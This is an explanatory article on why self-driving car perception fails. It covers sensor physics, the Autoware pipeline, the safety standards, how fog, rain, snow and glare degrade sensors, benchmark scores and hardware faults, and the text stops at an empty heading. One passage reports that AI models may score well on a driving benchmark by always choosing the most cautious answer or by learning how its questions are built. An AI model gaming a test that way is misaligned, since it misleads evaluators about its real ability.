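# Perception failures of autonomous vehicles: weather, debris, faulty sensors and harmless objects mistaken for solid ones

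## How a self-driving car turns sensor readings into driving decisions

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, accelerates and brakes using readings from sensors, usually some mix of cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar (which uses radio waves). The part of the system called perception uses software to turn these readings into a list of objects, road features and free space, and the car bases its driving decisions on that list. A perception failure is an error in the list that matters for driving, such as a missing pedestrian or a cloud of steam listed as a wall.

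The term "self-driving" covers two kinds of system, which differ in who should notice a perception error. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, distinguishes between them. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's driverless taxis, does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human supervision. Driver assistance, which NHTSA calls "Level 2 ADAS", controls both speed and steering while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over, as with Tesla's FSD (Supervised). If driver assistance misses an obstacle, the driver should brake, but a car with an ADS may have nobody in the driver's seat. A clean record for driver assistance therefore reflects both the machine and its supervisor, and cannot simply be used as evidence about a driverless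 car.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that its makers designed it for. An ODD might include city streets in rain but exclude freeways in fog. Staying within the ODD depends partly on perception, because the car often has to detect conditions such as fog with its own sensors.

### What each sensor measures

Suppose a cardboard box, 40 centimetres on a side, lies in the lane 60 metres ahead.

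A camera records the light from the box as a grid of coloured pixels. Of the car's sensors, it captures appearance in the most detail, and it is the one that can read a road sign or tell a red light from a green one. It does not record distance, and a small box nearby can fill the same pixels as a large one farther off. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in outward-facing sensors, lists camera depth as something software can only estimate from geometry. The software may use where the box meets the road, or how its image shifts between two cameras or two moments.

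Lidar measures the distance directly. If a laser pulse takes time *t* to come back, the distance is *d = ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A pulse returns from 60 metres in 0.4 microseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. (Some units measure a shift in the light's frequency instead.) The output is a cloud of 3D points on the surfaces facing the car. With beams a tenth of a degree apart, neighbouring points at 60 metres are about 10 centimetres apart, so roughly 16 of them fall on the front of the box, compared with about four at 120 metres. Those few points are enough to locate a surface but often too few to identify the object it belongs to. For this reason, Waymo (2026) pairs short-range lidars with its cameras, so that the software can attach measured distances to parts of the image.

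Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, and uses the reflections to measure the range, angle and relative velocity of objects. Darkness hardly affects it, but it captures shape poorly. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes a racing team's system that filtered radar data only for noise and outliers, because the measurements were already sparse. Newer imaging radars, including one that Waymo uses, return denser maps. Even so, a car approaches a stationary box at the same speed as it approaches the road surface and every signpost ahead, so the velocity readings that are so useful in moving traffic do little to distinguish the box from its surroundings.

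None of these sensors measures what the box weighs or whether anything is inside it.

Companies disagree about how many kinds of sensors a car needs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale, while Tesla's system uses cameras without lidar or radar. Waymo is defending its own design, and whether extra sensors help depends on how the car combines their readings into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion, and on whether the sensors fail at the same time.

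### From points to brakes

Commercial developers publish little of their code, so the box is easiest to follow in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists "error-free recognition" among its non-goals and presents the software as a platform for others to build on. Autoware's settings help explain how such a pipeline works, but they are a poor guide to how well the best commercial systems perform.

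Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the steps in version 2.0.0. One filter removes the ground from the lidar data, leaving the points above it, while a trained neural network searches the point cloud for objects. The default network divides the surroundings into cells 0.32 metres wide, over a square that extends 76.8 metres from the car in each direction. A box between 0.64 and 0.96 metres wide is two to three cells across. At a freeway speed of 30 metres per second, a car travels 76.8 metres in under 2.6 seconds.

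The network produces a position, shape, class and confidence score for each candidate object. The default model keeps only candidates that score at least 0.35, while a camera-only detector in the same package uses a threshold of 0.2.

The first problem with the box arises in classification. ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, carries the labels in a message format called *ObjectClassification*, which allows twelve. Eight are for cars, trucks, buses, trailers, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians and animals. The other four are "hazard", "over-drivable" (things a car can safely run over, such as a leaf), "under-drivable" (things such as an overpass) and "unknown". There is no label for a box. A network that learned mostly from vehicles and people may give the box a low score for every label, and the threshold then removes it.

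Clustering can still detect an object that the software hasn't recognised. The software takes the points left after ground removal, deletes those that match a stored map of the permanent surroundings, and groups neighbouring points into clusters. It outlines each cluster and keeps those that lie on a lane. This gives the object's position and outline but not its class. Versions that also use cameras give the cluster the class of whatever the image detector found in the same spot, if it found anything.

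The tracker then links detections from one moment to the next, gives the box an identity number and estimates its velocity. It publishes results ten times a second, and at freeway speed the car moves three metres between results. A track can survive when one detector briefly misses the object, but tracking cannot add detail that the detectors never supplied. An unlabelled clump may start a new track, but by default the tracker treats its size and orientation as unreliable. The prediction step then uses the lane map to estimate where each tracked object will go. This should be simple for a stationary box, but an error in the velocity estimate can make the system treat the box as moving.

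Planning comes last. According to Autoware's documentation, its stopping module checks, among other things, whether the object's type is one to stop for and whether the object lies within a set sideways distance of the planned path. Objects of unknown type have their own distance setting. If the object meets the conditions, the planner reduces the planned speed to zero before the car reaches it, and a controller turns the plan into a brake command. A wrong label can therefore prevent the car from stopping even when lidar has located the object to within a few centimetres.

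Newer systems run many of these stages inside large neural networks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time into objects and learned numerical summaries. A second component, trained with Google's Gemini model, uses camera images to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the Gemini component as similar to the systems Tesla and the British company Wayve say they use, and Waymo's system as a hybrid because it also has the fusion encoder.

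A pure end-to-end network turns pixels into steering commands without producing an explicit list of objects. Waymo's system does produce one, partly so that separate software can check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. If that check relies on the same list, it will miss any object the list omits.

### Known objects and occupied space

Detectors have trouble labelling other objects besides the box, because they learn fewer classes from driving datasets than there are kinds of object on the road. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) found that the largest set of classes for object detection, in the nuScenes dataset, had 23 entries, while datasets for classifying ordinary images may have thousands.

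Occupancy mapping divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates whether each one is filled, regardless of what fills it. Tong (2023), in *Scene as Occupancy*, notes that Mobileye and Tesla had both promoted the idea and argues that the usual 3D bounding box oversimplifies an object's shape. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) makes a stronger argument for the method, that a grid can register any physical structure, including road hazards that no class list defines. This makes it useful for detecting objects such as a ladder or a mattress in the lane.

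Occupancy methods still need to recognize objects. A plastic bag fills cells just as a concrete block does, and a car that stopped for every filled cell would stop for spray. Autoware's design excludes newspapers, plastic bags, water splashes and smoke from the obstacles the car must avoid, so some part of the software has to distinguish them from those obstacles. The same document groups cardboard with oil drums and wood as "road debris", although a driver would treat an empty carton very differently from an oil drum. Occupancy methods can also misjudge whether a space is occupied, especially when a network infers depth from camera images.

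In a false positive, perception reports an obstacle where there is none, or treats a harmless object as dangerous. In a false negative, it misses a real obstacle or treats a dangerous object as harmless. If the carton is empty and the car treats it as a solid block, that is a false positive, even though every sensor correctly registered a box. If the carton is full of floor tiles and the software classifies it as "over-drivable", that is a false negative, even though the box was in plain view. Lowering a score threshold such as Autoware's 0.35 generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives. How a car should brake given that tradeoff is a separate problem.

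### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A car can make an error about the box whether or not any of its parts are broken, and the car industry has a separate standard for each case. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Possenti and colleagues explain that the standard defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make a component fail. The fault may produce an error, which is a gap between a measured value and the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, in which the component no longer does what its designers intended. For example, a loss of power in a lidar laser is a fault. Fewer pulses return from the box, so the clump of points thins out and clustering may miss it.

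ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These lie either in the specification or in the performance of the electronics that carry it out. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard's concern as "correct but inadequate function". *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle under particular lighting. Similarly, a detector might miss a brown cardboard box against the glare of a low sun, even though the camera meets its specification and the detector runs as programmed. The standard excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and includes misuse that a maker could reasonably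 foresee, according to SIS's description of the Swedish edition, *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*.

The remedy depends largely on whether a sensor is faulty or is working as specified in conditions it can't handle. A mechanic can replace a weak laser, and a self-test can compare its output with the specification. A camera facing the sun would pass such a test, and improving its performance requires a different design, more training data or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). Researchers do not always separate the two kinds of problem. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for fog and rain as well as for broken parts, though they note that weather strictly belongs under ISO 21448 and that compound cases often involve both.

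### Where the public evidence comes from

Crash reports are the most systematic public source in the United States. NHTSA's order requires named companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system (ADS) or driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of the crash. For both kinds of system, these include crashes that cause a death, a trip to hospital for treatment or an air bag deployment, and collisions with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. ADS operators must also report tow-aways and many crashes that damage only property. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes and 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

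Those two totals are not comparable because the criteria differ and NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order. Many cars with driver assistance also send little data to their makers, who may never learn of a crash. Companies must file before they have verified the facts, and they can ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative and whether the car was inside its ODD, two of the entries most useful for understanding a perception failure.

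NHTSA's crash data exclude near misses. If a car brakes hard for an empty box and there is no collision, no report follows. If the car behind runs into it, the event can count, because NHTSA's definition of a crash includes cases where a vehicle contributes to one by braking. Phantom braking, which is sudden braking with no hazard to justify it, therefore enters the data mainly when it leads to a collision.

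In a defect investigation, NHTSA can demand mileage and technical details that the crash form omits, and it also draws on complaints from vehicle owners. Recall reports describe a defect and its repair. Investigations and recall reports cover only problems that a manufacturer or the agency has already identified, so they are good evidence that a failure can happen but not of how often it does.

Companies hold the mileage data and choose which results to publish. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Such figures count outcomes, so they leave out every misread object that happened to do no harm. The US also has no performance standard to compare them with yet. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium in July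 2026 to gather data for the first one.

Academic benchmarks count perception errors directly by running software on shared recordings in which people have labelled the correct answers. However, Possenti and colleagues found that public datasets for difficult conditions concentrate on weather and largely neglect hardware, calibration and firmware faults, and combinations of them. Scores averaged over a fixed list of object classes also don't measure how well the software detects objects outside that list.

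## How fog, rain, snow, smoke and glare degrade each sensor

Particles in the air scatter a wave strongly when they are about as large as its wavelength or larger. Fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre, and car lidars typically use infrared light at 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres, so fog interferes with both cameras and lidar. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog almost unaffected but are scattered more by large raindrops, which are close to that size.

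### Fog

Fog affects a camera image in two ways. It scatters away some of the light coming from an object, and it scatters daylight from elsewhere into the lens. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a paper on a simulated driving dataset, model both effects with a standard equation:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*aR*)

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records, *J* is the object's brightness in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog and *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through. *R* is the distance to the object, and *a* is the extinction coefficient, the rate per metre at which fog removes light. Fog adds the same amount of light to two objects at the same distance, so the difference in their recorded brightness changes only by the factor *t*, and contrast falls as exp(−*aR*).

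A lidar pulse crosses the fog on the way out and again on the way back, so its return carries a factor of exp(−2*aR*).

Panwar and colleagues define the visibility *V* as the distance at which contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value, so the coefficient is *a* = ln(20)/*V*, or about 3/*V*. At a visibility of 100 metres, *a* is about 0.03 per metre. For an object 50 metres away, about 22% of the camera's contrast and 5% of the lidar signal remain. For an object 100 metres away, 5% of the contrast and about 0.25% of the lidar signal remain.

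These figures assume that the fog is uniform and weakens infrared and visible light equally. Real fog drifts, and even in the indoor fog hall where Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024) tested sensors for *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, visibility varied between 17 and 23 metres when set to 20. The 5% threshold is a convention. The paper's lidar formula corresponds to a 2% threshold, which raises *a* to about 3.9/*V* and cuts the lidar signal at 50 metres from 5% to 2%.

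A lidar's maximum detection distance also depends on how much light the object reflects, how powerful the laser is and how weak a return the receiver can register, so the formula alone doesn't give that distance. In the model that Weihmayr and colleagues use, a point counts only if the received power exceeds the receiver's threshold, and the lidar needs ten such points to detect a pedestrian.

Suppose a dark coat reflects 10% of the laser light and a white van reflects 80%, and lidar can detect the coat up to 30 metres away in fog with 100-metre visibility. If returned power falls with the square of distance in addition to the loss from fog, as it does for an object wider than the beam, lidar can detect the van up to about 49 metres away. In clear air, the same eightfold difference in reflectivity would extend a 30-metre range to 85 metres. Making the laser eight times as powerful would also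 extend the coat's detection range in fog only to about 49 metres, so raising laser power is an inefficient way to extend lidar's range in fog.

In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, with 50-metre visibility, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres. According to the attenuation formula, 1.3% of the signal remains at that distance.

FogDrive leaves the radar data unchanged because published measurements show so little effect from fog at 77 gigahertz. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but it means FogDrive isn't evidence that radar works in fog.

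### False returns from fog, smoke and exhaust

Fog scatters some of a lidar's laser light straight back to the sensor. This backscatter can produce points where there is no solid surface. If the reflection from nearby droplets is stronger than the weakened reflection from a car behind them, the lidar may report the droplets and miss the car. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), which simulates this effect at 100-metre visibility, describes a veil of ghost points that can hide real objects at close range.

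*Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of lidar in real fog in an indoor hall. The lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground in dry air but about 2,000 in fog, and a ring of false points formed around the sensor. Visibility was about 8 metres, far worse than most drivers encounter, so the test is better evidence of how fog degrades lidar than of how much it usually does.

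Exhaust, steam and smoke form clouds with edges, so a formula for uniform fog describes them poorly. *Fog-FWL* (2026) tested something closer to these clouds by blowing machine-made fog between a lidar and target vehicles, then comparing the strength of each reflection with and without the cloud. It classifies a recording as "hard" when less than 40% of the signal remains on average, and at that level parts of the vehicles tend to disappear. This can happen at a 60% average loss, well below the 95% in the fog example, because a patchy cloud can block some pulses almost completely while others pass beside it.

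The lidar in that study stores the full curve of returning light from each pulse, which can contain one peak from the cloud and a weaker one from the car behind it. A lidar that reports a single point per pulse may record only the cloud. This difference matters when a car follows a bus on a cold morning, because software that groups nearby points into clusters may classify a dense exhaust plume as an object in the lane. These results apply only roughly to smoke, because fog-machine droplets mostly scatter light, while soot also absorbs it. Smoke was at issue in a recall by Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company.

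Such clouds affect radar less. The 2021 review *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* found that airborne particles such as fog and dust have little or no effect on radar.

### Rain, spray and wet roads

Rain weakens a lidar signal much less than dense fog does, because raindrops are large and far apart. Radar signals, however, lose more strength in rain than in fog. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports that a 77-gigahertz signal loses about 10 decibels per kilometre in heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour. A signal travelling to a car 100 metres ahead and back would lose about 2 decibels, leaving about 63% of its power.

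The same survey gives a much higher loss for lidar than for radar, 35 decibels per kilometre, but that figure is for a visibility below 500 metres and is close to what the fog formula predicts there. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) modelled both sensors in the same rain and found that radar lost more signal than lidar, although neither lost much. The rain formulas that Weihmayr and colleagues use also give a higher loss for radar, about 11 decibels per kilometre compared with 9 for lidar at 25 millimetres of rain an hour. In terms of signal loss, radar's advantage over lidar is therefore mainly in fog.

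Raindrops also reflect radar waves back to the sensor. In the experiments by Sezgin and colleagues, the radar detected raindrops up to about 5 metres away in rain of 16 millimetres an hour, and up to about 11 metres away at 98 millimetres an hour. It still registered many points on the test car in every condition. But a car is an easy target, and the 2021 survey describes simulations in which heavy rain made it harder to separate the signal from interference for a target that reflects as little as a pedestrian.

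Rain can make a radar appear to detect a pedestrian better if its performance is judged only by the number of points it records. In rain of 98 millimetres an hour, Weihmayr and colleagues recorded more radar points than they expected around a pedestrian dummy up to 15 metres away, and they attribute the excess to the rain.

Other vehicles throw up spray near the road surface, often in a cloud that moves with them. The 2021 review of radar influences lists spray as a possible cause of false positives. Lidar can also detect spray, and a cloud that keeps pace with a truck may last long enough for the tracker to treat it as an object.

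A puddle reflects most of a lidar pulse away from the sensor, like a mirror, whereas dry asphalt scatters the pulse in many directions, so some light returns. In rain, the lidar used by Sezgin and colleagues recorded about 8,000 ground points instead of 14,000, a loss they attribute partly to puddles. If the deflected pulse hits a car and returns by the same route, the software places a point below the road. Reflections of headlights and traffic signals in wet asphalt cause a similar problem for cameras.

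A wet road also makes late detection more dangerous because the car needs more distance to stop. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 26 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet, with a one-second reaction time. The wet figure assumes a friction coefficient of 0.25, towards the slippery end of the range they give. Lidar that reaches 36 metres, as in the densest fog in FogDrive, would cover the dry stopping distance but not the wet one.

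### Radar ghosts

Radar can report a ghost target, an object that doesn't exist, in any weather. Metal and concrete reflect radar waves well, so a signal may bounce off a guardrail, a tunnel wall or another vehicle on its way to an object. The radar calculates the object's position as if the signal had travelled in a straight line, and so reports an object where there is none.

Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead and a guardrail runs 4 metres to the right of both vehicles. A radar signal that bounces off the rail on its way to the car and again on its way back travels as far as it would to a car 31 metres away and back, and it arrives from the direction of the rail. The radar therefore places a second car 4 metres beyond the guardrail, 8 metres to the right of the real one.

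A map of the road can help reject a ghost like this. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025), a study of radar in tunnels, found that ghost points appear outside the roadway and that those from a single vehicle shift between frames. The study also traced the reflections back to their source and used them to locate vehicles hidden behind others.

Ghosts are harder to remove when the direct and reflected signals overlap. According to *DoGFlow* (2025), the signals can then interfere and distort the measured range, angle or velocity, so that points on one object appear to move at contradictory speeds. This is a problem for a system that relies on radar to tell moving objects from stationary ones.

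### Snow

Falling snow blocks some laser pulses and reflects others, and settled snow changes the shape of everything it covers. Until recently, most research treated snow as noise in the air. In simulations that treat it this way, detection steadily worsens as snowfall increases. An earlier study of real recordings reported drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection, but it pooled datasets recorded with different lidars, so the equipment may have caused some of the drop.

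In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) ran five lidar detectors on two datasets of real snow and found that accuracy at detecting cars rose with snowfall in both. One dataset has 4,100 labelled frames from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, in which snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the lidar points. The other comes from Canada and has milder snow. They analysed the datasets separately and sorted the frames by the number of snow points.

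The snow in the air was still harmful. When Yang and Bos filtered out the snow points, accuracy improved by an average of 6.7% on the Michigan data, though it barely changed on the Canadian data. But even after filtering, accuracy rose with snowfall. The best explanation they found was that the number of lidar points on each car also increased with snowfall, even though the cars in heavier snow were no closer to the sensor.

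Yang and Bos attribute the extra points to snow making a car larger and less shiny. Car paint reflects much of a laser pulse away from the sensor when the pulse hits at a shallow angle, whereas snow scatters light in all directions. They cite their own controlled comparison of clean and snow-covered vehicles, which found both effects.

This is good evidence that counting snowflakes is a poor way to measure how hard detection is, but much weaker evidence that snow is safe for lidar. The datasets don't show the same cars in clear weather, and the analysis covers only cars. A pedestrian may collect little snow and still be hidden by it. Yang and Bos leave smaller and softer targets to future work.

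The effect of snow on radar depends mainly on the snow's water content. According to the 2021 review, ice affects radar less than liquid water does, so dry snow generally interferes less than rain.

### Glare and darkness

Above a certain brightness, a camera pixel saturates and records the same maximum value however much more light reaches it. When the sun is just above a traffic signal, the pixels around the signal may all have this value, and software can't recover the lost detail. Light scattered inside the lens also washes out other parts of the image. A shorter exposure preserves detail in bright areas but can leave a pedestrian in the shade almost black.

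Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but the infrared in sunlight adds noise to its receiver. Sunlight and darkness have little effect on radar. A car that relies on cameras is therefore the most exposed to glare. The US regulator's low-visibility investigation of Tesla's driver assistance covers sun glare as well as fog.

Measurements of real glare are hard to find in the main weather datasets, which usually label fog, rain and snow. Vassilev and colleagues report that, in tests run mostly in simulation, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect on five image detectors looking for a stop sign. But the lowest sun position in the first part of their study was 10 degrees below the horizon, which is night, so the low-sun result reflects darkness more than the glare of driving into a sunset.

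Darkness was also a serious problem in the indoor tests by Sezgin and colleagues, where the image detector often missed an approaching car even though nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The car's lights were on, but no other light was shining on it.

### Detection scores in real weather

Early work on fog relied heavily on adding artificial fog to clear photographs. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, by Bijelic and others (2020), was an important step towards real data, collected over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and infrared sensors. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), the resulting dataset contains about 12,000 road samples and 1,500 from a fog chamber, and its real fog has visibility of 20 to 100 metres. The 2025 study used only 442 of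 the fog samples for testing.

K-Radar, a later and now widely used dataset, contains camera, lidar and radar recordings from a wider range of weather. Its radar also measures height. *RADE-Net* (2026) compares published detectors on K-Radar. The table gives their average precision for 3D detection of ordinary cars. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real cars and makes fewer false detections.

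| Sensors (detector) | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 46.9 | 54.8 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar (VPFNet) | 81.2 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 44.9 | 63.1 | 36.9 |
| Radar (RTNH) | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 44.5 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

Lidar scores far higher than radar in normal weather, but it loses more than half of its score in heavy snow, where radar scores higher. Radar's scores stay between about 41 and 53 across the conditions tested. Its main limitation in these tests is its modest accuracy in good weather.

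The radar detector scored higher in fog than in normal weather. Fog can't sharpen a radar signal, so the foggy recordings probably contained easier roads or traffic. That difference must also affect the lidar scores, so lidar's drop from 81.8 to 48.8 doesn't measure the effect of fog alone. Because K-Radar has only 58 driving sequences to divide among all its weather types, a few unusual roads can change the score for one type.

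The weather labels are also a rough guide to what the camera could see. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted the sequences by image quality and classed 21 as clean. In another 9, weather obscured the whole image and no objects were visible. The remaining 28 had both clear and obscured regions.

Controlled rain avoids some of these problems. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) builds on recordings from an outdoor test track, where sprinklers produced rain of known intensity and the targets stood 10 to 112 metres from the sensors. This setup lets researchers change the rain while keeping the scene the same, but it covers a much narrower range of scenes.

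### Detection scores in simulated weather

Simulation allows exact comparisons because it can show the same street with and without fog. In 2023, researchers released two influential sets of artificial corruptions. According to Possenti and colleagues, one set, Robo3D, tests lidar, and the other tests 3D detectors against 27 corruptions, including weather, sensor noise and misalignment.

NuScenes-C applies this approach to the nuScenes dataset. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports how existing detectors perform on it at five levels of severity. These are the detectors' scores on clean data and at the most severe level, again out of 100 but averaged over several object classes.

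| Sensors (detector) | Clean | Fog | Rain | Snow | Sunlight | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (DETR3D) | 34.3 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 2.0 |
| Lidar (CenterPoint) | 56.3 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Camera and lidar (BEVFusion-MIT) | 66.9 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 0.5 | 56.3 | 62.1 |

In sunlight and at night, the camera performs much worse and the lidar hardly changes, which fits the physics. The snow results are harder to believe as a forecast. Simulated snow removes about 98% of the lidar detector's score, whereas a lidar detector on K-Radar lost about 55% in real heavy snow, and Yang and Bos found that cars became easier to detect as snowfall increased. The comparison is loose because the datasets and detectors differ. Still, the simulation adds false points and removes real ones without putting any snow on the cars, and its highest severity level doesn't correspond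 to any fixed road condition.

FogDrive contains 666 simulated scenes, half in daylight and half at night. Each scene appears in clear air and at three fog levels, defined by visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Panwar and colleagues trained an image detector on the clear scenes and tested it on all four versions. Its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.69 in clear air to 0.56, 0.46 and 0.27 as the fog thickened. Most of the loss came from missed vehicles. In the densest fog, where many vehicles were beyond the 50-metre visibility, the detector found only about a quarter of all vehicles.

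A second detector, trained separately for each fog level, scored 0.69, 0.72 and 0.65. Much of the original loss therefore came from unfamiliar images, and the vehicles were still detectable. This is encouraging for developers who can collect enough foggy data, but the method may do worse in real fog, because the training and test fog came from the same equation and real fog varies more.

Removing haze from the images first worked less well, with the best method recovering only a third to a half of the lost accuracy. Panwar and colleagues tuned a neural network on their own foggy images. It produced the most realistic images of any method but did no better for detection than a simple technique from 2009. An image can look clear to a person but lack the faint edges that a detector needs.

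Lidar held up better in these tests, partly because they counted only vehicles within 40 metres. One lidar detector trained on all three fog levels scored 0.93 in light fog and 0.78 in dense fog. More training data couldn't restore the distant points the fog had removed. Adding radar to a camera-and-lidar system raised its score by about one percentage point at each fog level, a small gain given that the simulated fog didn't affect the radar.

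### Judging what the sensors can still see

An autonomous car in fog has to interpret its sensor readings and determine which ones are reliable. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability in vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

One benchmark contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 test frames from the K-Radar dataset. One group concerns observability, such as how clearly each sensor shows a particular vehicle and which sensor shows it best. A second group concerns positions and movements, and a third covers risks and safe actions. The models tested received the camera image along with overhead images made from the lidar and radar data.

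OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 42% of the observability questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55%. They scored 92% and almost 100% on choosing a cautious response to poor visibility, but only 54% and 72% on judging whether a proposed path was safe. Yan and colleagues conclude that models recognise the need for caution without understanding where the danger lies. But the high caution scores may not show that the models recognise this need, since a model that always chose the most careful option would probably do well on those questions.

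Bad weather explains less of the models' poor performance than the benchmark's purpose suggests. On questions about how well a single sensor could see an object, GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather, 38% in fog and 54% in sleet. Gemini scored 56% in normal weather and 57% in fog. These models seem to have trouble interpreting lidar and radar pictures in any conditions, perhaps because they rarely saw such pictures in training. Gemini's scores may also be less reliable, because Yan and colleagues used the same model to refine the questions and labels before people checked them.

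Training on the benchmark's own examples raised the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 44% to 65% on observability and from 52% to 99% on judging paths. The second gain is so large that the model may partly have learned how the questions were built. On real rainy scenes from another dataset, the training raised the model's score from 63% to 64% with both camera and lidar, but lowered it from 56% to 54% with the camera alone.

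## Dirty, broken and misaligned sensors

Mud, a cracked lens or a loose bracket may affect only one sensor, but the problem lasts until someone cleans or repairs it, whereas bad weather usually affects every sensor of one type on the car and then passes. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five categories by origin. Hardware faults lie in the sensor's own optics, mechanics or electronics. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor and include dirt and weather. Calibration faults are errors in the stored values that describe how a sensor measures and which way it points. Software faults arise in the sensor's built-in processing, before any object detector runs. Synergistic faults are combinations of faults. The table gives examples from their review.

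| Origin | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dead pixels, cracked lens | Weak laser, worn scanner | Weak amplifier, failed antenna elements |
| Environmental | Droplets or condensation on the lens | Mud or ice on the window | Dirt or water on the cover |
| Calibration | Wrong focal length, shifted mounting | Wrong range offset, tilted mounting | Beam pointing off its axis |
| Software | Missing half of a frame | Missing sector of the scan | Outdated list of targets |
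| Combined | Cracked lens that lets in moisture | Unsteady scanner in fog | Warped housing near reflective walls |

Partial faults are often harder to deal with than total ones. If a lidar stops transmitting, its point cloud is empty, and a simple check for missing data will catch it. A camera with a smeared lens still delivers images on time and in the right format, but the street may look emptier than it is. A lidar that has turned by half a degree still produces a sharp, complete point cloud, but everything in it is slightly out of place. Possenti and colleagues consider gradual drift especially troublesome because the system keeps working while its sensors' readings slowly diverge.

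### Worn and broken parts

A dead pixel is a minor camera fault because it spoils one value among millions, but a faulty image sensor can cause parallel bands across the whole picture. A strong laser, such as one from another vehicle's lidar, can permanently damage pixels and leave bright lines in the image.

As a lidar's laser ages, it loses power, and the lidar's range shrinks. In clear air, the light returning from an object wider than the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so halving the laser's power cuts the range to 71% of what it was. A dark coat that was just detectable at 100 metres must now be within 71 metres to be detected. The lidar still detects nearby objects normally, so the loss is easy to miss on a slow street.

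Many lidars stack their beams vertically, and if one beam fails, a row of points disappears. The cardboard box from the first section would lose about a quarter of its 16 points at 60 metres, and could lose half of its four points at 120 metres.

Radar has fewer moving parts, but its amplifiers and antenna elements can weaken or fail. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released with their review models the antenna loss as −20 log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels, where *f* is the share of elements that have failed. If half of them fail, the loss is 6 decibels, which leaves a quarter of the power. The power returning from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance, so this loss cuts the detection range to about 71% of its original value. Evidence from real cars is thin. The study that Possenti and colleagues cite for both faults modelled an aircraft's radar.

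Hardware faults can also add false points to lidar data. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) shows examples from tests on public roads. In one, an internal component failed and scattered noise across the lidar's entire field of view. In another, a lidar without proper electromagnetic shielding picked up interference as it passed a mobile phone mast.

### Dirt on lenses and windows

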